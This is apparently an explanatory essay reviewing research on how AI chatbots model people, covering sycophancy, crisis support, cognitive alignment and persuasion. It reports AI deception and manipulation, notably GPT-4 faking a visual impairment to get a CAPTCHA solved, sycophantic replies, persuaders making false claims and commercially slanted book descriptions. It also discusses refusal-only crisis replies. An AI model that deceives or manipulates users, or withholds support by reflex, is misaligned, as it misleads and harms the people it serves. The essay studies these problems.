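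Records of past conversations may mislead anyone who uses them to learn how replies affect people, as in the earlier example of counsellors who gave a helpline number mostly to the callers who sounded worst. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (2020) examines this problem, which it calls "circumstance-based confounds", using the complete anonymised archive of Crisis Text Line, a free service on which counsellors exchange text messages with people in distress. The paper studies counsellors' general tendencies and simulates a policy for allocating counsellors to texters, which is more tractable than predicting how one sentence would affect one person.

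In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental-health problems and had used chatbots for emotional support. About half reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. Participants whose chatbots suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.0). Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable association with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% interval 0.66 to 1.86).

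The survey does not show that chatbots should recommend friends instead of helplines. A chatbot may suggest friends mostly to people who have mentioned having some, and those people are better placed to contact one. The interval for professional referrals is also wide enough to include a useful benefit. Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one time cannot establish cause and effect.

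Records are even less useful for predicting the effect of a reply that nobody has tried. If everyone who asked about closing an account was told the procedure, no amount of data from those conversations will directly show how asking "How have you been since you lost the job?" would have affected them. Predicting that requires some theory of how people respond, or an experiment.

An AI system's words also affect who uses it later and what those users believe. If people who dislike flattery stop using a chatbot, the remaining conversations will make flattery look popular and harmless, and a developer who retrains the chatbot on them will get more flattery.

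### What sycophancy does to people

Experiments avoid the confounding found in records by assigning replies at random. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or proposed to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. The models were also tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged that all of these posters were, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

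In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial ones do, and the rest talked to one that the researchers had made less agreeable. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

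Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, offer a possible explanation based on an exploratory analysis. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and said less about how that person might see things. The experiment measured what people intended to do after one conversation, but didn't track whether they later apologised. Because it compared two chatbots, part of the difference may come from the less agreeable one persuading people that they were wrong. Even so, random assignment makes the experiment much better evidence about the effect of a chatbot's words than any survey.

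The result is a problem for a chatbot that learns from its users' approval. A model that predicted only which reply people would like best would select the sycophantic one. To avoid the harm, the system or its developer must also predict how the reply will affect the user's judgement and dealings with people outside the conversation.

This does not mean the chatbot must understand each user individually. The effect persisted after Cheng and colleagues controlled for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, although people with a positive view of AI were more affected. A developer who knows this about people in general can train a chatbot to endorse less, so in this case the developer can have most of the necessary understanding.

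### When the same words help one person and harm another

Other cases are harder because the effect of the words depends on the person's feelings. "You did what was right for you" may relieve someone tormented by groundless guilt, but it may also persuade someone who has treated a friend badly that they have nothing to apologise for. The man with the dog might welcome a suggestion to talk to his sister, but it could make him feel worse if he already believes he is a burden to her.

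That belief is common among people who take their troubles to chatbots. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 62% said they had turned to AI because they did not want to burden or worry someone, about twice as many as said they could not afford professional help. Most were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. One participant feared being admitted to hospital because nobody would be able to look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease. If a chatbot tells this person to "please contact a professional", it is repeating an option the person is afraid of.

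Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who says he is thinking of killing himself and partly wants to do it. The highest-ranked reply acknowledged what he had said and then showed standard crisis resources. Participants were split on connecting him to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. Participants without recent suicidal thoughts ranked resources and handovers an average of 1.30 places above replies that continued the conversation. The average difference was 0.54 places among those with such thoughts and 0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk, who may most need outside help.

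A preference about an imagined conversation does not show what would keep somebody safe. People with and without recent suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits from chatbots, but those with such thoughts reported more reliance, more destabilising experiences and more harmful behaviour by the chatbot. The chatbots may have treated them worse, similar replies may have affected them differently, or they may have had different kinds of conversation. Measuring average satisfaction would not reveal any of these possibilities.

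### Why a model of consequences has to include minds

Some researchers propose to make neural networks safe by surrounding them with a controller that can veto their outputs. *AI and World Models* argues that such a controller needs a model of people, because to veto harmful outputs it must predict their effects on people's minds and relationships as well as on physical objects. A household robot's controller can use physics to predict that a pan will fall, but it would need a very different sort of theory to predict how a checklist will affect a man who has just lost his job.

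According to the paper, such a theory is a long way off. Theories of social life generally lack the strengths of good theories in natural science, which have known limits, explain a great deal of data with few assumptions and make definite predictions. The paper proposes giving the controller a theory of mind so that it can predict what users will think of a reply, but also describes people's own theory of mind as "highly unreliable". People are often wrong about what others think of them, and an AI system will often have little evidence about a particular user's state of mind.

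Its answer is to represent this ignorance with a wide spread of probabilities and to block anything that might be unsafe. But not answering the man with the dog could also be unsafe. If the controller is unsure whether each option is safe, including silence, this rule gives it no way to choose.

The unreliability of human theory of mind is also a weaker objection than it seems. People often misread each other and still help, partly because they notice misunderstandings and correct them. *AI and World Models* itself describes speakers repairing their shared understanding when it breaks down. So the chatbot may not need to guess the man's state correctly from his first message, as long as it allows that it may be wrong and asks a question that would reveal the mistake.

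### How chatbots handle a crisis

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) tested five language models on just over 2,000 messages from mental-health datasets. Each model answered every message three times. Another language model scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists, practitioners and academics with experience of mental illness helped write.

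Most replies scored well. The share of harmful ones ranged from 0.26% for OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to 2.79% for xAI's grok-4-fast. But about 60% of the messages showed no sign of a crisis, which makes these averages misleadingly low. For messages about self-harm, the share ranged from 1.2% for gpt-5-nano to 17.5% for grok-4-fast, and for messages about suicidal thoughts, from 0.35% to 6.4%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The differences between the models suggest that developers can prevent many harmful replies to explicit messages with today's methods.

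All five models were weak on indirect or ambiguous signs of danger and relied heavily on formulaic replies. Experts find ambiguous messages difficult too. When one expert classed a message as an anxiety crisis, another classed it as no crisis about half the time. The text alone is often not enough to tell what state the writer is in, so even a better reader would need to ask questions.

The test can also miss poor replies in cases like the man's. The scoring model received a label for each message, such as "suicidal ideation" or "no crisis", and applied only the criteria for that label. His question about a dog registration would probably have received the label "no crisis". Under those criteria, a clear, relevant reply that does not assume anything is wrong scores well, so a brisk checklist could have earned full marks. Each model also received only a single message without any history,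 so the test could not detect an error that grows over a conversation.

### Whether fixed rules are enough

If understanding people is so difficult, developers could try to rely on simple rules instead. For example, a chatbot could give the number of a crisis line and decline to say more whenever a user mentions suicide.

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that some major chatbots already behave roughly like this, largely to protect their developers from liability. They accept that refusing protects users from unreliable guidance and prevents deliberate misuse. But refusing also withholds support from users who may have nobody else to talk to. A teenager who has just described his distress for the first time may take a standard referral as a rejection and not try again.

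They suggest instead that chatbots act like "community helpers", the teachers, religious leaders and peers who learn to recognise warning signs, calm people down and connect them to help. Such a chatbot would ask directly how much danger the user is in and respond in proportion. It would keep talking to him while helping him find a next step he could take, perhaps by practising a call to a crisis line. It would also say that trained people are more reliable than it is, and recommend emergency care where necessary, even if he objected.

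The proposal is plausible, but Kaveladze and colleagues offer no trial showing that it leads to better outcomes than refusal and referral. Seven of the fourteen authors work or have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and the paper suggests legal protection for developers who follow agreed guidelines. Both facts are reasons to want independent evidence, though they don't make the argument wrong.

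Much of the community-helper approach is a set of rules. One of them, "Ask directly about the danger", reduces the need for guesswork, which supports the critics who think a trustworthy chatbot needs only a modest model of human behaviour. But teachers and priests bring a lifetime of experience with people to their training, so they already have a rough idea of what the guidance means by responding "proportionally". A chatbot following the same guidance would have to get that idea another way.

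Fixed rules work best against replies that would be wrong no matter who received them. A chatbot should never give anyone instructions for suicide, encourage self-harm, promise secrecy it cannot guarantee or tell a user in distress to avoid other people. Enforcing these rules requires recognising certain kinds of text, which is much easier than working out what a particular person feels. The rules could prevent many harmful replies. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 54% of participants reported that a chatbot had encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief.

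Reinforcing beliefs is harder to forbid. Chandra and colleagues used their simulation to test a rule that a chatbot may say only true things. The rule reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because a truthful chatbot can still choose which truths to mention. In the simulation, an impartial chatbot gives a misleading piece of evidence 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot that selects facts to agree with a gloomy user can find a misleading one in 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of rounds. Whether a true fact is misleading depends on what the user already believes and what else they have heard.

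Warnings about sycophancy also have limits. Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and made the best possible allowance for it, spiralled less often but remained vulnerable. In one real case, an accountant named Eugene Torres came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral. Changing the chatbot's tone is also unlikely to help. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies had much the same effect on people's judgements whether the tone was warm or machine-like, and whether people believed the advice came from a person or an AI system.

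A rule also has to be triggered by something. The crisis-line rule would do nothing for the man with the dog, because he never mentions suicide. Widening it to cover anyone who mentions a lost job would send crisis numbers to a great many people who only want to close a bank account. Formulaic replies have costs of their own: 64% of the participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey who had received generic or repetitive replies said that chatbots should not respond that way, and people who received more of them reported worse outcomes. (This is another correlation, so the replies may not be the cause.)

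The gentler rule of asking everyone who mentions a recent loss how they are would cover him, but the chatbot would still have to interpret his answer. If he writes, "Don't worry about me, I just want things to be tidy for my sister," he could be an organised man moving house or somebody saying goodbye. The chatbot could follow another rule and ask him directly whether he is thinking of killing himself, but if he says no, it still has to judge whether to believe him.

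## Whether an AI system must reason the way its users do

To infer what the man with the dog wants or predict how a reply will affect him, a chatbot has to know how he reasons, but it doesn't have to reason that way itself. If he has concluded that his sister would be better off without him, a good listener can understand how he reached that conclusion and still reject it.

Advocates of cognitive alignment want an AI system to reason the way its users do and to report its reasoning faithfully. For example, a doctor may have to decide which of two patients receives a kidney. A system might predict that she will favour the patient with children, then recommend the other because of survival statistics. This system has a model of the doctor but is not cognitively aligned. A neural network trained to copy her choices would usually agree with her, but nobody could read its reasons. A cognitively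 aligned system would weigh children, years of life and time on the waiting list roughly as she does, and show her how it weighed them. To do this, it needs a process model, which represents how she reaches her decisions, and it must use that model to make its own decisions as well as to predict hers.

### The case for shared reasoning

Keswani and colleagues observe that when the stakes are high, people want to know why a system decides as it does so that they can foresee where it will fail. An explanation only helps if people understand it, and familiar reasoning is probably easier to understand. People may also care about the reasons themselves. For example, someone who delegates a moral decision may want the system to make it for what she considers the right reasons.

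Most current methods provide neither reasoning that is familiar to users nor a reliable account of how the system reasons. Language models can write out their reasoning, but Keswani and colleagues cite work by Barez and others showing that these accounts often differ from the computation that produced the answer.

Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether familiar reasoning makes explanations easier to understand, and their evidence for the idea is indirect. In one study, dermatologists trusted a melanoma-detecting program more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. In another, military medics and members of the public were more willing to delegate triage decisions to systems they thought decided as they would. Researchers have tested whether people understand the results of fewer than 1% of methods for explaining AI decisions.

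These studies show what makes people trust a system, which may differ from what makes it trustworthy. If a program mistakes a warning sign for something harmless and a dermatologist does too, their agreement will make her more confident in her error. Shared reasoning makes a system more trustworthy only if it helps people notice when the system is wrong.

It is also unclear how similar the reasoning must be. Medics in one study were willing to delegate to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, within professional limits. But medics who ignored group membership when choosing whom to treat often refused to delegate to a colleague who put members of his own group first. Some differences in reasoning may therefore be tolerable while others rule a system out.

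### What people said they wanted

Keswani and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had asked people directly whether they want AI to think like them. They surveyed 150 Americans through Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants, and excluded eight who finished unusually fast or slowly. Participants read about three kinds of AI. The first could not explain its decisions accurately. The second could, but its reasoning might feel "unfamiliar or foreign". The third could too, and it reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would. Participants had to assume all three were equally accurate.

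About 87% of participants could imagine some situation in which they would prefer the human-like system, but this is a weak test of preference. Of 16 particular uses, there were five in which a statistically significant majority preferred it, including advice on moral dilemmas, the allocation of scarce medical treatment, bail and the choice of military targets. For software faults, investment risk and card fraud, participants tended to prefer the system with unfamiliar reasoning. Many had no preference about which system forecasts the weather or schedules meetings.

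Participants also rated individual qualities of an AI system for two life-and-death uses, kidney allocation and self-driving cars in unavoidable accidents. Most called accuracy essential, while just over a quarter called it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and about another quarter called this very desirable.

The survey then compared high-stakes with low-stakes uses in general. When the stakes were high, participants rated it 0.37 points more important, on a scale from 0 to 5, that a system decide as they would. This was the smallest increase among the five qualities. The ratings rose by 0.80 points for giving a clear explanation and by 0.76 for correcting the participants' own biases. People apparently want a system to decide as they would but without their mistakes, and sometimes it cannot do both.

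The best evidence that people value similarity for its own sake comes from a ranking of six systems. Participants typically ranked a human-like system they could not modify above a machine-like one they could modify, although both were easy to understand. If similarity mattered only because it aids understanding, they should not have preferred the human-like system.

The descriptions may have influenced the answers, since "thoughtful, informed" is more flattering than "foreign". The assumption of equal accuracy also rules out the choice people are most likely to face, between a familiar system and a better one. In the ranking, "accuracy" meant agreement with what the participant would decide given enough time and information, so a system with better judgement than the participant would have counted as less accurate wherever it disagreed with that decision.

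Keswani and colleagues argue that some people and organisations may refuse to let an AI act in their place unless it is cognitively aligned with them. This is a weaker claim than their title might suggest. They do not say that cognitive alignment is always best in high-stakes settings, or that it is enough to justify using AI in them. Their claim could well be true, but it is about which systems people will accept. A system that reasons quite differently from its users could still deserve their reliance.

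### A model of who should get the kidney

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, which shares five authors with the position paper, presents a method for learning how a particular person decides. It works as follows:

1. The person sees many pairs of patients and each time chooses who should receive the kidney.
2. For each feature of a patient, such as the number of dependants, the model learns a simple rule that turns the feature into a score.
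3. The model adds up each patient's scores.
4. It converts the difference between the totals into a probability that the person will choose one patient over the other.

In symbols,

P(*a* over *b*) = σ(Σ [*h*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) − *h*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ)]).

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the values of feature *i* for the two patients, *h*ᵢ is the rule for that feature, and Σ adds over all features. The S-shaped function σ turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a large difference into near certainty. With the usual choice of σ, this is the noisy-choice formula for two options, except that the value of each option comes from rules a person can read.

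One of the simulated decision-makers in the paper gives a patient one point each for having any dependants, waiting more than six years, and standing to gain more years of life than the other patient. Suppose Ann has two children, has waited three years and would gain ten years of life, while Bill has no children, has waited seven years and would gain fifteen. Ann gets one point and Bill gets two. The decision-maker adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the difference, so it picks Bill about 84% of the time. Nothing would change if Ann had four children instead of two, which a model that gave every child the same weight would not capture.

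The paper proves that the formula describes any decision-maker who satisfies three assumptions about how people choose, plus one technical condition. The order in which the patients appear must not matter. The probability of choosing Ann over Carol must follow from the probabilities of choosing Ann over Bill and Bill over Carol. The effect of changing two features must follow from the effect of changing each alone. A looser version of the formula lets the rule for one feature depend on another feature. In the model of a real participant, P4, years of life gained mattered only when a patient had no dependants, and having one child instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one.

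The researchers fitted a separate model to each person, using 70% of that person's choices, and tested it on the rest. There were 15 people in one study and 40 in another, with over 300 usable choices each on average, as well as five simulated decision-makers with known rules. The average shares of choices that the models predicted correctly were:

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated |
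|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (a fixed weight for each feature) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The readable rules did not reduce accuracy here. But the results for real people are weak evidence that the model has found how they actually reason, because logistic regression, which cannot represent a rule such as "any children or none", did about as well. The standard deviations, between 4 and 11 percentage points, are much larger than the gap between the two models. The simulated decision-makers are a better test because their rules are known, and the model recovered the thresholds at one dependant and six years' waiting.

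The formula did not beat the comparison models for a simulated decision-maker who counts how many features favour each patient. One likely reason is that such counting can produce circular preferences. Ann can beat Bill on two of three features, Bill can beat Carol on two, and Carol can beat Ann on two. The formula gives each patient a single total, so it can't represent these preferences. Real people sometimes have circular preferences too, and the paper acknowledges that its assumptions describe an ideal that people don't always meet. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether users understand or trust these models.

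### A partner that people can understand

*Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, by Collins and colleagues, describes "thought partners", systems that work with people on tasks such as planning, learning or writing. A good partner should understand the person's goals, limits and possibly false beliefs. The person should be able to understand the partner, and the two should share an accurate picture of the task and the world. A partner can meet these requirements without reasoning like the person.

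Collins and colleagues propose giving an AI system explicit models of the task, the world and the person, instead of hoping that such models emerge from training on text. They would model people as making good use of limited time, memory and attention, which explains many mistakes without treating people as hopelessly irrational.

WatChat, an example from programming, answers questions about why a program produced a surprising result. It represents possible misconceptions as faulty versions of the rules the computer follows. It then looks for a misconception that would have led the programmer to expect a different result, and writes an explanation to correct it. WatChat has to reproduce the programmer's faulty reasoning, but it would be useless if it relied on that reasoning for its answers.

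Another system, CLIPS, infers what people are trying to do from their words and actions together. A cook says, "Can you prepare the vegetables while I knead the dough?" CLIPS considers possible goals and applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | words, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(words, actions | goal).

Suppose pizza and soup seem equally likely at first, but someone making pizza is nine times as likely as someone making soup to say and do what the user has. The probability of pizza rises to 90%, and the system can choose vegetables that suit a pizza. A language model estimates how likely a person with a given goal would be to use the user's words, and the explicit model does the remaining calculations.

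These examples show that explicit models can work in narrow settings, but not that they are necessary. Collins and colleagues judged in 2024 that the language models of the time did not robustly simulate human thinking. Their partner for doctors was still a proposal.

Mutual understanding is nevertheless a more plausible requirement for trustworthiness than shared reasoning. A program could check a prescription against thousands of drug interactions, which no doctor does in her head, and then tell her which two drugs clash. She can check that explanation without repeating the program's search. However, a system could give a familiar but false account of its unfamiliar reasoning. The kidney model avoids this because the rules it displays are the rules it uses. A transparent scoring system would too, even if it resembled nobody's reasoning. The need for faithful explanations is therefore a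 reason to make models readable, but only indirectly a reason to make them human-like.

### Whether good performance is enough

Keswani and colleagues argue that in some important settings people want AI to think like them, or would benefit if it did. They are responding to the view, which many people would share, that a system's results matter more than its reasoning. They quote a 2021 paper in which Korteling and others argue that trust in AI should rest mainly on objective performance, and they agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria.

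This reply is weak for a weather forecaster, because anyone can compare the forecasts with the weather, and a forecaster that is right more often deserves more reliance no matter how it works. The reply is stronger for kidney allocation, because no later event reveals who should have received the kidney. Developers can measure how often the system agrees with a doctor on past cases, but when the next unusual patient arrives, the doctor may have to judge the system by its reasons, as with the man's message.

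Keswani and colleagues respond to the worry that human-like reasoning makes systems less accurate. They argue that it need not, in principle, and cite the kidney results. But accuracy there meant predicting what people would choose, which gives a model of human reasoning an advantage. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) cites a different result from the game of Go. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without any record of human play, surpassed AlphaGo, which had learned from human games. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can discover that human habits are mistaken, but there is no comparable rule for showing that the human values in a kidney model are mistaken.

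A system that reasons as its users do is also less useful as a second opinion. Suppose a doctor and a program each miss 10% of tumours, and a tumour is caught if either spots it. Together they miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if the program reasons exactly as the doctor does. Keswani and colleagues accept that systems with unfamiliar methods can catch errors that people miss, but they also cite evidence that teams of people and such systems do not generally do better.

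Modelling one person's reasoning may also require too much data from that person to be practical. The kidney participants judged 60 pairs a day for ten days, which few busy doctors would do. Keswani and colleagues suggest starting with narrow tasks and asking people to explain their choices, so that fewer choices are needed. Such explanations are sometimes wrong, but they may still be accurate enough to greatly reduce the data needed.

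### Copying people's mistakes

Rodemann and colleagues object to training a system to match observed human behaviour before its release. RLHF, in which people's ratings shape a chatbot's replies, is the best-known example. The people observed may differ from those the system will serve. They may tend to agree with any statement put to them, or to favour the first option on a list. The system's earlier answers may also change their preferences. Once a model has learned these distortions, they are hard to separate from everything else it has learned.

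Rodemann and colleagues give the example of people who prefer Ann to Bill, Bill to Carol and Carol to Ann. These people usually agree, in the abstract, that preferences should not go in circles, but they lose track, especially when there are many options. A system that copied their choices would copy this lapse of attention. Rodemann and colleagues would rather align systems with principles that people accept on reflection. One procedure adds whatever follows logically after each answer. If someone prefers Ann to Bill and Bill to Carol, the system records that she prefers Ann to Carol without asking her. This prevents circles, but asking might have revealed that her choice between Bill and Carol was a slip.

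They also report a comparison of two methods for generating text with GPT-2 XL, an early language model. One produced text that was statistically closer to human writing. The other scored higher on a fixed formula for coherence and variety, and between 57% and 73% of human evaluators, depending on the collection of texts, found its output more coherent. So imitating what people write is not always the best way to give them what they like to read. But the experiment relied on observed human preferences to settle the comparison, and Rodemann and colleagues distrust that kind of evidence. They also concede that training on human feedback can improve performance and let a smaller model perform as well as a larger one.

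Their objection applies only partly to cognitive alignment, which aims at the reasoning a person would endorse when calm and well informed. The kidney model already rules out circular preferences, but it learns its rules from people's actual choices, so it could learn their prejudices as easily as their principles. Keswani and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who says she values varied educational backgrounds but whose choices strongly favour elite universities. They suggest showing her the conflict and asking whether to change the model or her decisions. This is possible because the model's rules are readable, whereas the conflict might be hard to detect in a neural network trained on the same choices. Somebody still has to decide which version of her reasoning counts as hers, and that decision is another normative assumption that cannot be inferred from her choices.

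Some people would also endorse bad reasoning no matter how long they reflected on it. A doctor might believe that patients who drink deserve less help, and a cognitively aligned system would apply her belief faithfully. She might trust the system completely, but the patients on the waiting list rely on it too, and its resemblance to her gives them no reason to trust it. If each doctor had her own version, a patient's chances could depend on which doctor was on duty.

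Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), who edited a workshop on theory of mind in AI, suggest in *ToM4AI 2026* that human-like social intelligence perhaps should not be the ultimate engineering goal. People might be less likely to mistake AI systems that lack it for something human, and those systems might avoid some harms to which people are vulnerable. Yet the editorial also says that human biases can be useful in social life, because they foster trust and help people predict more quickly what others will think or do. It leaves open whether a machine could have the benefits of theory of mind without the attachments and fears that shaped it in humans.

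These are reflections rather than findings, and they partly conflict. Collins and colleagues distinguish human-centred systems from human-like ones, which offers a way to accept the doubts without giving up on understanding people. A human-centred system takes account of what people know, want and can keep in mind, but it can still reason and present itself as a machine.

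## How the ability to understand people enables manipulation

A system can use its understanding of people to help them or to exploit them. Suppose a bank's AI system must choose between two messages about a loan, and uses a model of human behaviour to forecast how customers will respond. It predicts that 20% will sign up if it sends a plain message, and that 90% of those will understand the terms. If it sends an urgent, flattering one ("You've been specially selected, but only until midnight"), it predicts that 60% will sign up, but only 40% of those will understand the terms.

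Suppose a bank's AI system forecasts how customers will respond to a plain message about a loan and to an urgent one, then sends the message whose forecast response the bank scores higher. A system built to advise customers would send the plain message, because it aims for borrowers who know what they are agreeing to, while one built to sell would send the urgent message to get sign-ups. The forecasts are the same in both cases. Learning more about people improves the forecasts, which makes an adviser better at advising and a seller better at selling, but it doesn't change how the bank scores responses.

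A well-meaning adviser can easily choose the wrong *U*. Out of 1,000 customers, the plain message produces 200 borrowers, of whom 180 understand the terms, while the urgent one produces 600, of whom 240 understand. If the adviser tells the system to maximise the number of informed borrowers, it will choose the urgent message, which also leaves 360 people with a debt they don't understand. To get the plain message, the adviser has to subtract points for uninformed borrowers. If each one cancels out an informed borrower, the plain message scores 180 − 20 = 160 and the urgent one scores 240 − 360 = −120.

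How chatbots describe the books they recommend depends heavily on their aim. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compares their descriptions of sponsored books and other books. Chatbots instructed to persuade used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for the sponsored books than for the others, and personalised their pitch 65 points more often. They also tended to attach warnings or other discouraging remarks to the other books. Without a persuasive aim, chatbots described both groups in much the same way.

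### The dual-use argument

Several researchers argue that theory of mind can be used both to help people and to manipulate them. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, gives the example of a user who asks for help with a tax return. She may want to find an adviser, fill in the form herself or learn how tax works, and a chatbot that can tell which will serve her better. It can also fit an explanation to what she already knows and leave out what she doesn't need. But if it can tell what she doesn't know, it can also leave out a fact that would change her mind. Street points out that users would find such omissions hard to notice and therefore hard to challenge.

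Street cites early signs of both problems: evidence that language models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed less knowledgeable, and a case in which GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to have a visual impairment. The CAPTCHA case is only an anecdote, but it is a clear example of a model choosing its words to create a false belief.

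A system may be able to infer a user's characteristics without being told them. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) describes experiments in which language models inferred writers' age, education and social class from anonymised text. In another experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers to predict such characteristics from a model's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 80% of the time on average in real conversations, and they improved as a conversation went on. A bank's chatbot might therefore be able to guess which customers were easy to frighten, even if the bank had deleted its customer records.

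Nguyen hopes to keep the useful parts of theory of mind and reduce the risks, for example by making a model unlearn selected knowledge. This could work for specific knowledge, such as the script of a common scam. It looks much less promising in the loan example, because an honest adviser also needs to predict that customers will misunderstand the urgent message.

### Why understanding does not produce care

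A system that understands people deeply might still not care about them. Street distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to understand how somebody feels, from affective empathy, the ability to feel it too. Theory of mind supports the first. Suppose a system predicts that a customer will panic if a message mentions a deadline. It has a reason to leave the deadline out only if it already counts her panic as bad. If it counts only sign-ups, it will mention the deadline to make her more likely to sign up.

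Understanding people may still be necessary for caring about them, even if it doesn't make a system care. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* assumes that advanced AI would understand human values, and argues that a system can care about people's preferences for their own sake only if it has preferences about preferences. But the same capacity makes spite possible, since a system that wants someone to be worse off also needs some idea of what would be bad for her.

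The paper also discusses two reasons for optimism. One is that GPT-4 had better theory of mind than earlier models, and human raters judged its behaviour to be better aligned. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI was also training its models to behave better over the same period. The other reason is that a sufficiently intelligent system might discover moral facts, if there are any, including that suffering is bad. But it would also have to be motivated to act on them, and people often do things they know are wrong.

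### Persuasion experiments

AI systems' ability to manipulate people matters more if they are good persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

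The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points compared with the control group. Ordinary members of the public shifted it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the winners of an online persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, averaged 8.3 on topics they had chosen and had about eight paid hours to research. Some of the debaters then spent another eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their conversations. Their average rose to 9.7, still 4.1 points below the AI's in the same experiment.

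In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

Most of these effects faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Still, 14 minutes is a short conversation, and a campaign or a company could talk to the same person every week. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

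A persuader who gives someone good reasons engages her reasoning instead of bypassing it, so changing her mind this way is not manipulation, and giving to Save the Children is hardly against anyone's interests. But participants appeared largely unable to tell good reasons from bad ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied. False claims, like true ones, were associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot. A dishonest operator could therefore use the same method with little risk that people would notice.

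The AI's lead seems to have come more from volume than from insight into people. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

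### Whether withholding human models would protect people

Some researchers hope to make AI safer by limiting what it knows about people, for example by keeping data about them out of its training. If AI systems persuade mainly by supplying information, limiting that knowledge may protect people less than those researchers suppose.

The best test so far is an earlier and larger study. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They measured how much each of several changes added to the persuasive effect:

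| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a predictor of belief change, for open-source models | 2.32 |
| The same, for models already tuned by their developers | 0.63 |

Tailoring used participants' stated views and reasons, and in some versions nine other facts about them, such as age and party. The average conversation shifted opinion by 9.4 points, so tailoring increased its effect by less than 5%. Moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences, both depend on engaging with the listener, and both did worse than the basic instruction.

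Anyone can instruct a model to use facts, without knowing anything about the person it is meant to persuade. This instruction also reduced accuracy. With one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under it, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, because telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

For political argument, then, the objection is largely right about personal data, because hiding participants' profiles from these models would have made them only slightly less persuasive. But the predictor of belief change is also a human model, and it is very close to the *f* in the loan example. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to forecast how far each possible reply would move the listener. At every turn, the system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one forecast to move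 the listener furthest.

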